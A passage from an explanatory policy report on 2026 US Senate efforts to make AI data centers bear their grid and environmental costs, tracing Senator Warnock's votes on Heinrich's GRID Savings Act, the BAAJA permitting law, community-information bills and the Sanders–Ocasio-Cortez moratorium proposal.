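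Warnock broke with most of his party to advance a bill much weaker than his own first condition. Roll Call did not report his reasons. He may have thought a weak bill was better than none, or wanted a chance to amend it, since the vote would only have opened debate. Ossoff had a more obvious motive, because his election was five weeks away and his campaign centered on household bills.

The bill would have changed little in Georgia at first. The PSC already had special rules for data centers above 100 megawatts, and its staff had just negotiated extra protections in OpenAI's contract. A new review might have mattered more after November, because Democrats will soon have a majority on the commission.

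Heinrich's GRID Savings Act (S. 5199), introduced on 3 August, would have FERC, the federal energy regulator, write a national rule for customers above 150 megawatts. According to Duyshart and Nober, these customers would pay the costs of connecting to the grid and guarantee those payments even if they closed. Critics of OpenAI's contract were worried that a closure could leave such costs unpaid.

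A national rule could also apply to Georgia more easily than FERC's existing efforts. In June, FERC ordered regional grid operators to create rules for large customers or justify the ones they had, but Georgia Power does not belong to a regional grid operator. The bill still would not fully meet Warnock's condition, because it deals with the cost of connecting a data center, and fuel or new power plants could still raise household electricity bills.

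### The permitting law

Heinrich got much of what he wanted through BAAJA, which he introduced in September with another Democrat and two Republicans. The nearly 500-page bill combined two aims that had separate supporters. It sped up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, and directed federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need.

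*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Heinrich's office, citing the power consultancy Grid Strategies, said data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. States could use the money to lower other customers' rates. Utilities would also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, which would make it somewhat easier to check whether Warnock's condition on electricity bills is being met.

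Warnock was not among the 25 senators listed in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) as voting against advancing the bill on 9 November. On 16 November he voted to limit debate on a revised text. Three days later he voted against final passage, as did Ossoff and four other Democrats who had voted yes on the 16th, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026).

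Warnock explained himself in a statement on 20 November. According to Bommarito Consulting's summary, he supports permitting reform but was concerned about safeguards for clean air and water and about local input on data centers. He had hoped amendments would address Georgians' concerns, and thought the next Congress could negotiate a better bill. The summary does not mention a moratorium.

In September Warnock voted to take up a bill that only asked states to consider making data centers pay, but in November he voted against BAAJA, which ordered federal regulators to require it. The difference between the votes lies in the rest of BAAJA, which narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who also wanted data centers to pay their share, warned that BAAJA would make gas-powered data centers easier to build, restrict states' ability to protect water quality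 and give communities less time to challenge projects, Greenwood reported.

If Merkley was right, BAAJA advanced Warnock's first condition but undermined his fourth, on pollution, so his no vote was consistent with a plan that required projects to meet all five conditions. His complaint about amendments also had some basis, since senators had objected to a proposed agreement on amendment votes. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also complained that his amendments to protect farmers' land never got a vote.

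On pollution, supporters argued that faster permits for long transmission lines could help clean energy more than fossil fuels, because wind and solar farms often need those lines to reach cities. Schumer voted for the bill. According to *The BAAJA Democrats* (Dunham, 2026), the 46 House Democrats who supported it had a median lifetime score of 95 from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members' votes. Democrats with strong environmental records disagreed about whether the bargain was worth it.

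The House passed BAAJA 249 to 176 on 1 December, and it became law two days later. Warnock's hope for a better bill now looks optimistic. Blum (2026) reported in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that observers thought any version of the bill was less likely to pass under Democratic control in 2027. Republicans also have less reason to bargain over data center costs because they already have the faster permits they wanted.

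The law includes a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which will offer technical advice to local governments. Warnock had asked the EPA for something similar in July, but he voted against the package that contained it. The program comes too late to help Effingham negotiate with OpenAI. It is unclear whether the law's changes to environmental reviews will affect Camellia's pending wetlands permit.

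### Information for communities

On 1 October, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, introduced two bills that would leave decisions about data centers to local officials but give them better information.

Their Data Center Community Empowerment Act would have the Department of Energy advise state, local and tribal governments on a project's likely effects on electricity, water and tax revenue. The department could not recommend approving or rejecting a project, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*. Curtis said the bills would inform local leaders "without Washington or industry making those decisions for them". Kemp's case for local choice is similar. BAAJA's assistance program appears to do some of what the act would do.

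Such advice could help a small county facing a company with many lawyers. But it would not have solved the problem Warnock saw in Effingham, where the officials who most needed advice had promised to keep the project secret. An official under an NDA might not have been able to ask for help unless the program kept requests confidential, and even then residents would not have known about the project.

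The Data Center Transparency Act would require the EPA to report every three months on data centers' water use, water pollution and greenhouse gas emissions. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, would report at least twice a year on the centers' energy use and effect on household bills.

These figures would be national, so they could show whether data centers in general were raising utility bills, but not whether a particular project in Georgia met Warnock's first condition. They would still help lawmakers write a workable version of that condition. Despite its name, the bill would not open local negotiations to the public.

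### A national halt

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had gone much further than Warnock by proposing an immediate nationwide halt to the construction of AI data centers. The halt would last until Congress passed laws to limit the centers' environmental harm, keep them from raising utility costs, prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

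Unlike Warnock's halt, which would lift project by project, this one would make even a company with a faultless project wait for Congress to regulate much of the AI industry. That could take many years, and the demands about jobs and wealth have little to do with how a data center affects its neighbors.

Developers could avoid Warnock's moratorium by moving to another state, but they could not avoid the national plan that way. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also proposed banning exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without similar protections, to discourage developers from moving abroad. Warnock had complained in August about the lack of federal guardrails, but he does not appear to have endorsed their bill.

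Noor judged the bill highly unlikely to pass the Senate. Support for a halt has grown since then. In June, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a nationwide moratorium, E&E News reported in *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. He is in line to lead the committee in January, when he could hold a hearing on the idea. About six in ten Americans support limiting the number of new data centers, according to the Associated Press.

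President Trump firmly opposes a moratorium and has called the backlash to data centers a "conspiracy", Boudreaux reported. If he vetoed a national moratorium, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.
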